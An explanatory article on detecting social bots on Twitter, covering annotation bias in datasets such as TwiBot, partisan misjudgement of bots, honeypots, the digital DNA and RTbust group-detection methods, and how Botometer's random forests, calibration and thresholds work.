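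The method turns 5,000 expert judgements into a million labels, but nobody looked at 999,000 of the accounts, so it can easily miss rare bots. If a million accounts include a network of 500 bots, a random sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. The classifiers would then have no example of that network to learn from.

The experts' mistakes can also spread to the labels Snorkel produces. Snorkel estimates how reliable each source is largely by comparing it with the others, and seven of the 15 sources were trained on the same 800 accounts. If the experts wrongly labelled a certain kind of person as a bot, all seven classifiers may repeat the error, and their agreement will make it look reliable. For the same reason, a new detector can score well on TwiBot-22 partly because it resembles the classifiers that produced the labels.

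### Why agreement is not accuracy

When annotators agree, other people with the same information would probably give the same answer, but that answer could still be wrong.

TwiBot-20's rule that at least four of five workers must agree makes labels more accurate when the workers' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose that is the case and each worker judges 80% of accounts correctly. At least four will then agree on the correct label for about 74% of accounts and on the wrong label for fewer than 1%. The remaining 26% will go on to the next step. Among the accounts that the vote settles, about 99% of the labels will be correct, compared with 80% for a single worker.

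But the workers all read the same guidelines and see the same profile, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and when they do, five votes are little more reliable than one. All five might mistake a retired campaigner for a bot because she has no profile photograph and retweets her party 200 times a day, or miss a bot that has a stolen photograph and copied tweets. In a 2017 test, people missed most of a newer generation of spambots that imitated ordinary users.

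Even Twitter's staff, who could see private data, found some accounts hard to classify. Twitter described a team that had to work out whether an account was automated, run by a person paid to behave like a bot, or run by a person who merely resembled one.

Test questions don't solve this problem. Each needs a known answer, so TwiBot-20's questions used obvious bots and obvious humans. A worker who gets 80% of those right may do much worse on the less obvious accounts, which matter most.

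Researchers can also raise agreement by removing the difficult accounts. For *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017), annotators labelled 3,000 accounts, 300 from each tenth of the bot-score range. They worked from examples of bots and humans, without precise instructions. The researchers then dropped every account labelled "undecided", as the TwiBot-20 team did with accounts on which it could not agree. The remaining labels are more reliable, but a detector is then tested on accounts that are easier to classify than Twitter accounts in general.

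TwiBot-20 tried to check its labels by comparing them with earlier findings about bots. As those findings predict, about 60% of its bots had fewer followers than accounts they followed, and the bots' usernames looked slightly more like random strings. But workers can see follower counts and usernames on a Twitter profile. If they share the common belief that bots have strange names, their labels will fit that belief whether or not it is true. Twitter warns against assuming that an account with a strange name is a bot.

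Careful annotation still has value. In *A Socio-Informatic Approach to Automated Account Classification on Social Media* (2019), Wang and colleagues compared experts with workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site and found that the experts' judgements were close to the best possible. This is a good reason to use experts on a small sample, as the TwiBot-22 team did, though experts who train together may share blind spots.

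### Mistaking political opponents for bots

Labellers who share a political opinion may make the same mistakes. In *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 656 people to distinguish bots with political personas from human users. Conservative profiles caused the most confusion. Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans, while Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots.

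A later experiment with 619 people, *Not our kind of crowd!* (2024), found a similar pattern. It used six bot profiles and six human ones. The coefficients in the appendix to *Not our kind of crowd!* imply these error rates for a typical participant:

| Mistake | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Calling a conservative human a bot | 33% | 22% |
| Calling a pro-Democratic human a bot | 15% | 26% |
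| Calling a conservative bot human | 54% | 67% |
| Calling a pro-Democratic bot human | 79% | 68% |

The Democrats were more than twice as likely to call a human a bot if that person was conservative. The Republicans' judgements depended much less on the account's politics. Both groups mistook most of the bots for humans. There were only 12 profiles, so the exact rates may depend as much on those particular accounts as on the participants.

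The same study included a survey of 452 Twitter users. Democrats and Republicans each thought that bots mainly supported the other party's goals.

Another experiment gave weaker evidence of political bias. For *Disagree?* (2021), Magdalena Wischnewski and three colleagues asked 151 participants to judge 24 made-up accounts that varied in their politics and in how bot-like they looked. Wischnewski (2022) reports in *Misinformation on social media* that people could generally tell the bot profiles from the human ones, and that agreeing with an account's politics made no significant difference across the whole group. The expected bias appeared only among younger participants who spent more time on social media and had come across bots before.

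This result is less secure than an effect across all participants, because researchers who look at enough subgroups will sometimes find a difference by chance. If the difference is real, it is a problem for labelling projects. Both TwiBot teams chose annotators who were active on Twitter, who are the people most likely to be familiar with bots.

Another explanation, from Wischnewski, is that some people use "bot" as an insult without believing that software runs the account. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* notes that people also apply the word to spammers and fake profiles, as well as automated accounts. Clear guidelines should reduce this problem, because annotators who have to apply a definition have less reason to use the label to express dislike.

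Letting annotators consult a bot detector may not help much. In a statement about Wischnewski's research, the University of Duisburg-Essen (2021) reported that participants mostly used such software to confirm an opinion they had already formed.

Voting also doesn't remove a bias that most annotators share. If five Democrats made mistakes independently at the rates in the table and decided by majority, they would label about 21% of conservative humans as bots, compared with 3% of pro-Democratic humans. Voting makes both kinds of mistake rarer, but the group would be eight times as likely to mislabel a conservative human as a pro-Democratic one, while a single Democrat would be only about twice as likely. A mixed group would do better, but neither TwiBot team reports its annotators' politics.

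In a study of a referendum or an election, this kind of error is worse than a random one. If annotators label one side's enthusiastic supporters as bots more often than the other side's, that side will appear to have used more bots.

### Labels that don't depend on judging each account

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by collecting accounts in a way that already indicates what they are. One method is to set up honeypots, which are accounts meant to attract spammers. Ordinary users have little reason to contact a honeypot because it belongs to no real person, so any account that does contact it is suspicious.

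Lee, Eoff and Caverlee ran 60 honeypots on Twitter from 30 December 2009 to 2 August 2010. The honeypots attracted about 36,000 accounts, or nearly three a day each. The resulting dataset contains 22,223 "content polluters" and 19,276 legitimate users, far more accounts than four students could label in a month.

Honeypots catch only accounts that approach strangers, which *A Socio-Informatic Approach* describes as an inherent limit of the method. A bot that only retweets one politician would probably never contact a honeypot. The method also selects for spamming rather than automation, so it can catch a person who follows thousands of strangers by hand to sell them something.

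Honeypots also supply no human accounts for comparison. Researchers have to collect those elsewhere, and a classifier may then learn superficial differences between the two collections. In later tests, researchers found this weakness in several public datasets.

Buying followers is simpler still, because a researcher who pays a vendor for them knows the accounts are fake. At $12 per thousand, the lowest price Cresci found, each account costs 1.2 cents, about a hundredth of what five human judgements cost at minimum wage. The vendor-purchased-2019 dataset, which the TwiBot-20 team lists, consists entirely of fake followers bought online.

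Some bots identify themselves as bots. The botwiki-2019 dataset has 698 such accounts from Botwiki, an online catalogue of bots, and since 2022 researchers have also been able to look for Twitter's "Automated by" label. Like purchased followers, though, these accounts are a weak test of how well a detector finds bots that hide that they are automated.

The label can also help researchers check a detector. *Discerning Reliable Cyber Threat Indicators for Timely Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) reports an inspection of 1,081 accounts that the researchers' model had classed as human and another detector, Birdspotter, had classed as automated. The researchers counted an account as automated if it carried the label, Twitter had suspended it or it looked like a bot to them. By this standard, their model was right about 1,049. They relied on profile pictures and descriptions to recognise humans,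 but a deceptive bot can copy these.

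## A 2017 test of people, classifiers and group comparison on the same spambots

Annotators usually judge one account at a time, as do most classifiers, so they can't detect that a thousand accounts behave alike. In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) collected groups of spambots (bots that spread advertising or propaganda) to find out how much this matters. They checked what share of these bots Twitter had removed, what share people recognised and what share existing detectors caught. They then tested a method that compares accounts with one another.

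### The bots and the people

Three groups of newer bots mixed their advertising or propaganda with harmless tweets:

- 991 accounts that retweeted a candidate for mayor of Rome;
- 3,457 accounts that promoted Talnts, a phone app for hiring artists;
- 464 accounts that posted links to products on Amazon.

The candidate, one of the runners-up, had hired a marketing firm that used the bots to publicise the campaign. (The researchers date the election to 2014, but Rome elected its mayor in 2013.) The bots' profiles used stolen photographs and invented biographies, and they had thousands of followers, most of them genuine users. They posted mainly quotations, songs and YouTube videos, at a rate of a few tweets a day, which would have kept them under a limit of 50. Whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted the message within minutes. Dozens of people replied to the bots' quotations and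 never got an answer.

For comparison, the researchers used 3,351 fake followers they had bought from three online vendors and several kinds of older spambots, including 1,561 that repeatedly advertised jobs. They found their 3,474 humans by sending a simple question to random Twitter users and keeping those who answered. An answer is good evidence that a human runs the account, though this method selects for people who reply to strangers.

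Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues labelled the newer bots by looking for similarities among the suspected accounts' tweets. Their paper *Social Fingerprinting* (2017) reports that two postgraduates labelled the Rome and Amazon accounts and a PhD student settled their disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the postgraduates' agreement was 0.82 for the Rome accounts but only 0.35 for the Amazon accounts, so the Amazon labels are much less certain.

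### What Twitter had removed

The researchers let the accounts run for years and then queried Twitter's API for each one. The API returns different error codes for accounts that Twitter has suspended and accounts that their owners have deleted.

| Group | Still active | Suspended by Twitter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rome bots | 95.2% | 4.6% |
| Talnts bots | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Amazon bots | 99.6% | 0% |
| Older spammers, from an earlier study | 88.9% | 8.6% |
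| Older bots that sent prize scams | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Fake followers | 25.4% | 73.5% |
| Humans | 96.5% | 0.2% |

The newer bots survived about as often as the humans, but so did most of the older spammers, whose accounts dated from 2009 on average. The researchers call that difference marginal. Cresci later summarised the results as Twitter removing 60% of older bots and 5% of newer ones. However, three quarters of those older bots were fake followers, and without them the figure falls to 17%. There is strong evidence that Twitter was good at removing fake followers and prize scams, but much weaker evidence that it had more trouble removing newer spambots than older ones.

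### What crowdworkers recognised

The team then paid 247 workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower two cents a judgement to label 4,428 accounts as spambots or genuine. Three workers judged each account and the majority decided. The workers correctly identified 91% of the older bots, which advertised jobs, and 92% of the humans, but only 328 of the 1,393 newer bots, or 24%.

The 24% combines groups with very different results. The workers recognised 51% of the Amazon bots and 8% of the Rome bots. They also mistook 8% of the humans for bots, so they did no better than chance at picking out the Rome bots.

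Workers qualified by answering more than 70% of the test questions correctly, and these questions used older spambots and easily recognisable humans. The 91% for older bots therefore partly reflects how the researchers chose the workers. The workers also had less information than the people who had labelled the accounts, because they couldn't compare accounts systematically. Their failure to recognise the newer bots supports the researchers' argument that a single profile may not contain enough evidence for a person to identify one.

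The paper's statement that workers "rarely agreed" about the older bots is probably wrong. It is based on a Fleiss' kappa of 0.007, but kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and chance alone produces a lot of agreement when most answers are "spambot". If each worker independently recognised 82% of these bots, the majority would be right about 91% of them and any two workers would agree on about 70%, but kappa would be roughly zero.

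### How the detectors scored

To test the detectors, the researchers mixed the Rome bots with an equal number of human accounts, and did the same with the Amazon bots. They did not test the detectors on the Talnts bots, the largest of the three groups.

Two of the detectors were supervised classifiers that classified each account separately: BotOrNot (the early version of Botometer) and a 2013 classifier designed for spammers who had learned to avoid detection. Three others needed no labelled examples and looked for groups of similar accounts. One relied mostly on the text of tweets, another on the use of links, hashtags, mentions and retweets, and the third was the team's own method, "digital DNA".

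| Method | Rome bots caught | Humans flagged | Amazon bots caught | Humans flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crowdworkers | 8% | 8% | 51% | 8% |
| BotOrNot | 21% | 8% | 95% | 2% or 8% |
| 2013 classifier | 17% | 14% | 41% | 15% |
| Grouping mostly by text | 36% | 30% | 31% | 35% |
| Grouping by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 94% | 6% | 93% | 9% |
| Digital DNA | 97% | 2% | 86% | 0% |

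(The paper's figures imply that BotOrNot flagged 2% of the humans in the Amazon test, but this is inconsistent with the accuracy it reports. A rate of 8% would fit.)

BotOrNot missed most of the Rome bots but caught more of the Amazon bots than digital DNA did. A detector's success with one group therefore did not reliably predict its success with another, even though the researchers considered both groups part of the same new generation of spambots.

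Comparing accounts did not always work either. Grouping accounts by the text of their tweets failed because the bots tweeted the same kinds of things as people. The method based on links and retweets at first put every account in one group, and worked only after the researchers replaced its grouping step. They already knew which accounts were bots, so the method's scores may be too high.

Later work suggests that these bots could be detected by judging each account separately. Yang, Varol and colleagues added the dataset, along with several others, to Botometer's training data in May 2018. They report in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) that the classifier's AUC on the kinds of accounts it had trained on rose from 0.95 to 0.97. In 2023, other researchers found that one simple question about each account separated most of this dataset's bots from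 its humans. The older classifiers may have failed largely because they had learned from different bots.

### Digital DNA, step by step

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2016), in *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection*, introduced the method, which borrows techniques for comparing DNA sequences. It works as follows:

1. Collect each account's tweets in order, up to the 3,200 that Twitter made available.
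2. Replace each tweet with a letter: A for an original tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet.
3. For every number of accounts, starting with two, find the longest unbroken string of letters that at least that many accounts share.
4. Find the point where the length of the shared string drops most steeply.
5. Label the accounts that share the long string just before the drop as bots, and the rest as human.

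Here is an invented example with five accounts:

| Account | Ten actions |
|---|---|
| Bot 1 | ATTATTATAC |
| Bot 2 | CATTATTATC |
| Bot 3 | TCATTATTAT |
| Person 1 | CCATCAACTC |
| Person 2 | ACCTTCACCA |

The longest string shared by any two accounts is CATTATTAT, nine letters, which appears in bots 2 and 3. All three bots share the eight-letter string ATTATTAT because they keep posting one original tweet followed by two retweets. The longest string shared by four accounts has two letters, and the longest shared by all five has one. The length drops most between three accounts and four, from eight letters to two, so the method labels the three accounts that share ATTATTAT as bots.

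The real strings were much longer. In the Rome test, the drop came after about 980 accounts, which shared a string of roughly 400 letters. The method caught 963 of the 991 bots and wrongly flagged 18 humans. In the Amazon test, it set the cutoff after about 400 accounts and missed 66 of the 464 bots.

Digital DNA doesn't use the text or posting times of tweets, so an operator can't evade it by rewording each message or by making some bots act a few hours after the others.

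But two unconnected accounts can also share a long string if both do the same thing nearly all the time. If 99% of a person's tweets are retweets, in random order, 3,200 tweets will typically include an unbroken run of nearly 400 retweets, about as long as the string that identified the Rome bots. Any two such people would share that run. For someone who tweets, replies and retweets equally often, the longest run of retweets would be about seven.

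In an experiment in *Social Fingerprinting*, Cresci and colleagues shuffled the letters of each bot's string 1,000 times to test whether operators could avoid detection by randomising the order of their bots' actions. The strings that bots shared became shorter but were still clearly longer than those shared by humans, because one kind of action dominated each bot's activity. This makes the method harder to evade, but it also suggests that the method partly detects repetitive activity, and a keen human retweeter can be just as repetitive.

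### The supporters missing from the test

The humans in both tests came from the random sample of Twitter users, who had little reason to behave alike. Real supporters of the Rome candidate would have been a much harder test. The 991 bots were half of the accounts that had retweeted the candidate, and the researchers left the other half out of the experiment. Some of those accounts presumably belonged to party workers and enthusiastic voters, whom a detector in real use would have to distinguish from the bots.

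The team's labelling of the bots also favoured digital DNA. The labellers looked for accounts that behaved alike, and the method scored well by doing the same. If the labellers had mistaken a few very active supporters for bots, digital DNA could have made the same mistake and been scored as correct.

The equal numbers of bots and humans also improved the method's results. Cresci and colleagues chose this balance because they expected to use the method on accounts involved in one event or campaign, where bots can be common. When they tried samples of 5,000 accounts containing 1% to 10% bots, the results got worse as bots became rarer. If the error rates from the Rome test held in a group of 10,000 accounts with 100 bots, the method would catch about 97 bots and flag about 190 humans, a precision of 34%.

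### Comparing when accounts retweet

In *RTbust*, Mazza, Cresci and colleagues (2019) tried a different kind of comparison on accounts that retweeted regularly. They collected every retweet in Italian from 17 to 30 June 2018, almost 10 million, and kept the 63,762 accounts that averaged between 2 and 50 retweets a day.

RTbust uses only the time of each retweet and of the original tweet. A neural network compresses each account's history into eight numbers, and a second program looks for dense clusters of accounts with similar numbers. RTbust labels every account in a cluster as a bot and all others as human, assuming that people's habits vary too much to form clusters.

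The researchers labelled about 1,000 accounts by hand, roughly half of them bots, and compared several methods:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| RTbust | 93% | 81% |
| RTbust with a simpler way of compressing the histories | 51% | 95% |
| Digital DNA | 66% | 90% |
| Botometer | 70% | 31% |
| Flagging the quarter of accounts that retweeted most | 35% | 36% |

Digital DNA still found most of the bots, but a third of the accounts it flagged were human, compared with 2% in the Rome test. It may be confusing frequent retweeters with bots, though the labels and the bots also differed between the tests. The results of group comparison again depended heavily on how it was implemented. With a simpler way of compressing the data, RTbust flagged nearly every account, and its precision was no better than labelling accounts at random. The researchers also chose RTbust's settings by checking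 results on the same labelled accounts, so its scores are probably somewhat too high.

RTbust found two networks that the researchers had not known about. One had 44 accounts and mostly retweeted Peugeot, Citroën and a motoring site. The other had almost 300 and promoted the singer Valerio Scanu. The researchers inspected the accounts and concluded that they were bots. Some of the timing patterns look automatic, but a very organised fan club might also produce that many accounts that retweet little except one singer.

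### The cost of looking for groups

Group comparison works only if the data include enough of the group. The researchers could find the Rome bots because they examined everyone who had retweeted one candidate. A random sample of 1% of Twitter accounts would have contained about ten of them, and a stream of 1% of tweets would have captured only about ten of the bots' 991 retweets of each message. Mazza and colleagues used Twitter's premium search service because the standard one did not guarantee complete results.

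The number of comparisons also grows quickly, because *n* accounts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of accounts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The 1,982 accounts in the Rome test form about 2 million pairs, the 63,762 in the RTbust study about 2 billion, and a million accounts would form about 500 billion.

Digital DNA avoids comparing every pair by storing all the strings in a suffix tree, a structure that lets it find the shared strings in time proportional to the number of accounts. But someone still has to download the tweets, up to 3.2 billion for a million accounts.

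Even with unlimited data, a small group is harder to find in a larger crowd. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä calculate how much harder in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026). For each pair of accounts, they estimate the probability *p* that two independent accounts would act at least as close together in time as these two did, then convert it into a score, −ln *p* − 1, which averages zero for unrelated pairs. One fast test can detect a group of *k* accounts among *n* only if the average score within the group is greater than √*n*/(*k* − 1).

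For 100 coordinated accounts among 10,000, the average score has to be about 1, or a typical *p* of about 1 in 7. For the same 100 among a million, it has to be about 10, or a typical *p* of about 1 in 66,000. A group of 1,000 among a million would be as easy to find as 100 among 10,000. The formula assumes a single group whose members all coordinate equally strongly, so it will fit real cases less exactly. It still explains why a method that works on one candidate's retweeters may miss the same bots in a search of all of Twitter.

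### People who act together

If a charity asks 500 supporters to post the same message at noon, their accounts will be closely coordinated even though each belongs to a real person. Group detectors can flag highly coordinated humans like these and miss small groups of loosely coordinated bots, which *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* lists as an unsolved problem. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers have had good results detecting coordination but only limited success distinguishing authentic campaigns from inauthentic ones.

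Cresci and colleagues suggested that a version of digital DNA that allows gaps in the shared string could detect people hired to post spam. This would be useful to Twitter, which might want to remove such accounts, but a researcher would be wrong to count them as bots.

Accounts can also form clusters without a plan, for example when many people react to the same news at once. Iannucci and colleagues tested their methods on 26 known influence campaigns mixed with ordinary accounts. In almost every case, the methods found a cluster denser than chance would explain, whether or not it was the campaign. Using only reposts of the same post gave fairly good results. But when the researchers combined seven kinds of activity, most accounts in the clusters were ordinary users, and median precision was between 4% and 22%, depending on how they modelled chance.

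## Botometer, a classifier trained on labelled accounts

Botometer judges each account separately, so a researcher can use it without collecting the activity of a whole group. Researchers at Indiana University released it in 2014 as BotOrNot and later replaced its classifier three times. Gallwitz and Kreil, who are critics of the tool, write that most studies of social bots rely entirely on automatic detectors, most commonly Botometer. By early 2022, Botometer had answered more than half a billion requests, according to *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022).

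| Version | Released | Features | Main change |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 1,150 | One random forest, trained on accounts from a honeypot project |
| 2 | May 2016 | 1,150 | Newer, hand-labelled accounts added to the training data |
| 3 | May 2018 | 1,209 | More kinds of bots, new features and easier-to-read scores |
| 4 | September 2020 | Over 1,000 | Separate forests for different kinds of bots |

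### From 200 tweets to 1,150 features

When a user entered an account's name, Botometer fetched the account's profile, up to 200 of its latest tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mentioned it. Version 2 turned this material into 1,150 features, which *Online Human-Bot Interactions* sorts into six groups. The table gives an example from each group and a reason it might help identify bots.

| Group | Example | Why it might help |
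|---|---|---|
| Profile | Number of digits in the username | Someone who creates thousands of accounts may add digits to find unused names |
| Friends | Share of the account's contacts with a default profile and picture | Simple bots often interact with other simple bots |
| Network | How many of the account's hashtags appear together | A bot that adds the same five hashtags to every tweet links them all |
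| Timing | Gap between one tweet and the next | A program may post at regular intervals |
| Content | Frequency of adjectives | Advertisements tend to use a lot of them |
| Sentiment | Happiness score of the words used | A propaganda account may always sound angry |

"Friends" here means accounts that the user retweets or mentions, and accounts that retweet or mention the user.

Choosing and calculating such measurements is called feature engineering. One measurement can produce many features, because Botometer summarises a list of values with eight statistics, such as the average, the maximum and the standard deviation. For example, it counts nine kinds of words in each tweet, expresses each count in two ways and calculates all eight statistics for each, which gives 9 × 2 × 8 = 144 features, about an eighth of the total.

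The extra statistics can reveal differences that an average doesn't show. Suppose one account leaves gaps of 10, 10, 10 and 10 minutes between its tweets, and another leaves gaps of 1, 2, 1 and 36 minutes. Both average one tweet every ten minutes, so a posting-frequency rule can't distinguish them. But the standard deviation of the gaps is zero for the first account and 15 minutes for the second.

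Many of the features overlap. In the version 2 tests, either the ten most useful features or the profile features alone were enough to reach an AUC of 0.9.

For version 3, Yang and colleagues added features to detect political manipulation. One compared an account's time zone with those of its followers, since it is suspicious for an account that claims to be on the US East Coast to have most of its followers in Moscow's time zone. Another checked for signs of deleted tweets, such as 500 tweets a day over the last two days from an account that has averaged one a day for five years. Botometer lost 49 features when Twitter later stopped supplying time zones and some language data through its API.

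The content and sentiment features assume that tweets are in English. For other languages, Botometer offers a separate score that leaves them out.

### How trees split accounts and a forest votes

Ferrara, Varol and colleagues reported in *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) that bots tended to have newer accounts and longer usernames, and that they retweeted more. A decision tree classifies accounts by turning differences like these into questions.

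Suppose the training data has 50 bots and 50 humans, and the learning procedure is choosing between two questions:

| Question | Accounts answering yes | Accounts answering no | Gini impurity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Is the account less than a year old? | 40 bots, 10 humans | 10 bots, 40 humans | 0.32 |
| Does the username have more than 12 characters? | 30 bots, 20 humans | 20 bots, 30 humans | 0.48 |

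Gini impurity measures how mixed a group is. It equals 1 − *p*² − *q*², where *p* and *q* are the shares of bots and humans, so it is 0.5 for an equal mixture and 0 for a group of only bots or only humans. The question about age lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.32, more than the question about usernames does, so the tree starts with age.

The procedure then looks for the best question within each of the two new groups. For the 50 newer accounts, the best question might be whether more than 70% of an account's tweets are retweets. This could split them into one group of 38 bots and two humans and another of two bots and eight humans. The procedure keeps splitting until each group contains only one kind of account or can't be usefully split further. To classify a new account, the program follows the questions to one of these final groups and uses that group's label.

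The procedure tries many features and cutoffs, so researchers don't have to choose a limit, such as one year or 50 tweets a day, in advance.

A single decision tree can easily learn coincidences in its training data. If the only three accounts with 14-character usernames happen to be bots, the tree may use that length as evidence of a bot. A random forest reduces this problem by combining many trees, and Botometer uses 100. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the labelled accounts and considers only a random selection of features at each split (commonly the square root of the total, or about 34 of 1,150). The trees therefore make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when their results are combined. The raw bot score is the share of trees that classify the account as a bot.

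### How accurate the early versions were

Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) trained the first version, described in *BotOrNot*, on about 15,000 bots and 16,000 humans from the honeypot project of Lee, Eoff and Caverlee. They tested it by cross-validation, training the classifier on nine tenths of the accounts and testing it on the remaining tenth, then repeating this until they had tested it on every tenth. The AUC was 0.95. They warned that this probably overstated the tool's performance by 2016 because the training data was old.

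*Online Human-Bot Interactions* reports that the AUC fell to 0.85 when the same classifier was tested on the paper's newer, hand-labelled accounts.

Training and testing on the old and new accounts together raised the AUC to 0.94, but that figure includes the easier honeypot accounts. A classifier trained and tested only on the newer accounts reached 0.89. Even when a classifier was trained on both collections, it typically scored the newer bots around 0.6, compared with 0.9 for the honeypot bots. Yang and colleagues put the AUC of the early versions at 0.90 to 0.94, which is a fair summary for accounts like those in the training data.

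### Why a score of 0.7 isn't a 70% chance

The raw score is a share of votes, but it looks like a probability. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), a survey of AI research, described Botometer's output as "a probability value". Some users thought a score of 0.3 meant that software posted 30% of the account's tweets.

The vote share can be misleading. If 60 of 100 trees vote "bot", the detector seems unsure, even though nearly all the training accounts with 60 votes may have been bots. Yang and colleagues found that most raw scores lay near the middle of the range, where the share of accounts that were bots rose steeply, so a small difference in votes could mean a large difference in probability.

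Version 3 corrected for this with Platt scaling, which converts raw scores to probabilities using an S-shaped curve:

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*as* + *b*))

Here *s* is the raw score, and a fitting procedure chooses *a* and *b* so that the results match the labels as closely as possible. With the invented values *a* = 12 and *b* = −6, a raw score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, 0.6 becomes 0.77 and 0.7 becomes 0.92. The curve always rises, so the accounts keep their order and the AUC does not change.

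The website then multiplied the calibrated score by five to keep people from reading it as the chance that an account was a bot. A score of 0.92, for example, appeared as 4.6 out of 5. Roughly half of the training accounts were bots, so a calibrated score of 0.92 means that 92% of accounts with that score would be bots if half of all accounts were. The share of bots on Twitter is much lower, so the score overstates the chance that an account is a bot.

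After these changes, more than 80% of 731 surveyed visitors to the website found the scores easy to understand. They may still have misunderstood the scores, and most respondents already used the tool.

### Allowing for how rare bots are

Version 3 also introduced the Complete Automation Probability, or CAP, which takes the base rate into account. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(bot | *S*) = P(*S* | bot) × P(bot) / [P(*S* | bot) × P(bot) + P(*S* | human) × (1 − P(bot))]

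P(bot | *S*) is the probability that an account with score *S* is a bot. P(bot) is the prior, the share of accounts one would expect to be bots before seeing any scores. P(*S* | bot) is the probability that a bot would get that score, and P(*S* | human) is the probability that a human would.

For example, suppose that 12% of bots and 2% of humans get a certain score, which makes it six times as likely for a bot. Among 1,000 accounts, the prior makes a large difference:

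| Prior | Bots with this score | Humans with this score | Probability of being a bot |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 6 | 19 | 24% |
| 0.15 | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| 0.50 | 60 | 10 | 86% |

Botometer used a prior probability of 0.15 that an account is a bot. At that prior, a score has to be 51 times as likely for a bot as for a human before the probability that the account is a bot reaches 90%. If half of all accounts were bots, and the prior were therefore 0.5, the score would only have to be nine times as likely.

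The value of 0.15 is the upper end of a published estimate that 9% to 15% of active English-language accounts were bots. The researchers made that estimate with an earlier version of Botometer, so the calculation is partly circular. Botometer also applied the same prior to every sample, although Yang and colleagues point out that a collection of suspicious accounts needs a higher one.

The other two probabilities in the formula come from fitting a smooth curve to the scores of the labelled accounts. Bayes' rule can correct for the rarity of bots, but it can't correct for unrepresentative training data. If a new kind of bot typically scores 0.2, and the labelled bots almost never do, a score of 0.2 will count as strong evidence that the account is human.

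Version 4 changed what CAP means. According to CNetS's *Botometer V4* (2020), an announcement from the Indiana research centre that develops the tool, it now gives the probability for accounts with a particular score or higher. Yang and colleagues give the example of a raw score of 0.96 with a CAP of 90%, which means that 90% of the accounts scoring at least 0.96 are bots. This is the precision a researcher would get by using 0.96 as the threshold. (They call the remaining 10% a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of all humans that a detector flags.)

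The new CAP is useful for choosing a threshold but easy to misapply to a single account. Suppose 100 accounts score at least 0.96, and 49 of the 50 highest-scoring accounts are bots, but only 41 of the other 50 are. The group is then 90% bots, but an account in the lower-scoring half has only an 82% chance of being a bot.

### Thresholds and changing scores

To count bots, researchers have to choose a threshold score. On the raw scale, 0.5 is the most common choice, but some studies use 0.7 or 0.8. Pew Research Center compared Botometer's scores with human labels for 206 accounts and found that a threshold near 0.43 gave the highest accuracy.

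The choice of threshold can reverse a study's result. To show this, Yang and colleagues collected 2,000 tweets about Apple shares and 2,000 about the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. With a threshold of 0.5, bots appeared to send a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets, but with 0.7 they appeared to send a larger share of the Apple tweets. Many of the scores in the cryptocurrency discussion were around 0.6, while the Apple discussion had more scores close to 1. Both findings were statistically significant, so a researcher who tried only one threshold would have had no warning that the other gave the opposite result.

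Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the whole distribution of Botometer scores between groups of accounts. If a study needs yes-or-no labels, they advise labelling some of its accounts by hand and choosing the threshold that works best on them. Researchers then have to do some of the labelling that Botometer was meant to replace, but labelling a few hundred accounts is much quicker than labelling a million.

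An account's score also changes over time, because Botometer uses only its latest 200 tweets. These cover about three months for someone who tweets 16 times a week, but only four days for someone who tweets 50 times a day. An active campaigner could therefore get one score in the week of an election and a different one a week later. Researchers who query Botometer months after collecting an account's tweets will be scoring different behaviour from what they collected.

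### Why one forest misses unfamiliar bots

The fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.85 suggested that Botometer had trouble with bots unlike those it was trained on. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues investigated why in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020). They trained random forests on one collection of accounts and tested them on others. Humans usually still got low bot scores, but bots often did too, so recall fell more than precision. Bots' behaviour seemed to vary more between collections than people's did.

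They also compared three kinds of bots from the 2017 dataset of Cresci and colleagues to see which feature best separated each kind from the other two. The best feature was variation in the frequency of adjectives between tweets for the older spambots, an unusually high ratio of accounts followed to followers for fake followers, and variation in the emotional intensity of tweets for the newer spambots. The paper attributes this last result to political messages, but that explanation is doubtful because only about a fifth of the newer spambots in the dataset supported a candidate.

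A forest can learn to detect several kinds of bots at once, but the largest groups have the most influence. Version 3 was trained on more than 67,000 accounts. If 500 of them were a new kind of bot, a question that identified all 500 would barely reduce the overall impurity, so most trees would split on other questions first. An account of the new kind might then get only 35 votes out of 100, from the trees that had learned to recognise it.

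### Version 4's specialised forests

To avoid this, version 4 used an "ensemble of specialised classifiers". It works as follows:

1. A general forest, trained on all kinds of bots together, gives the account a bot score.
2. Six specialised forests each give it another score. Each has learned from one kind of bot and an equal number of humans.
3. The program subtracts the general forest's score from 1, to measure how strongly that forest favours "human".
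4. It compares this number with the six specialised scores and finds the highest of the seven.
5. If a specialised score is highest, that becomes the final bot score. Otherwise the final score is the general forest's original one.

The six kinds are fake followers, spammers, self-declared bots, "astroturf" (political bots and accounts that simulate popular support), financial bots that tweet about shares, and other bots. The website showed a score for each kind, so a user could see which one an account most resembled.

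Here are three invented accounts:

| Account | General forest's bot score | Its support for "human" | Highest specialised score | Final score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary user | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 (spammer) | 0.10 |
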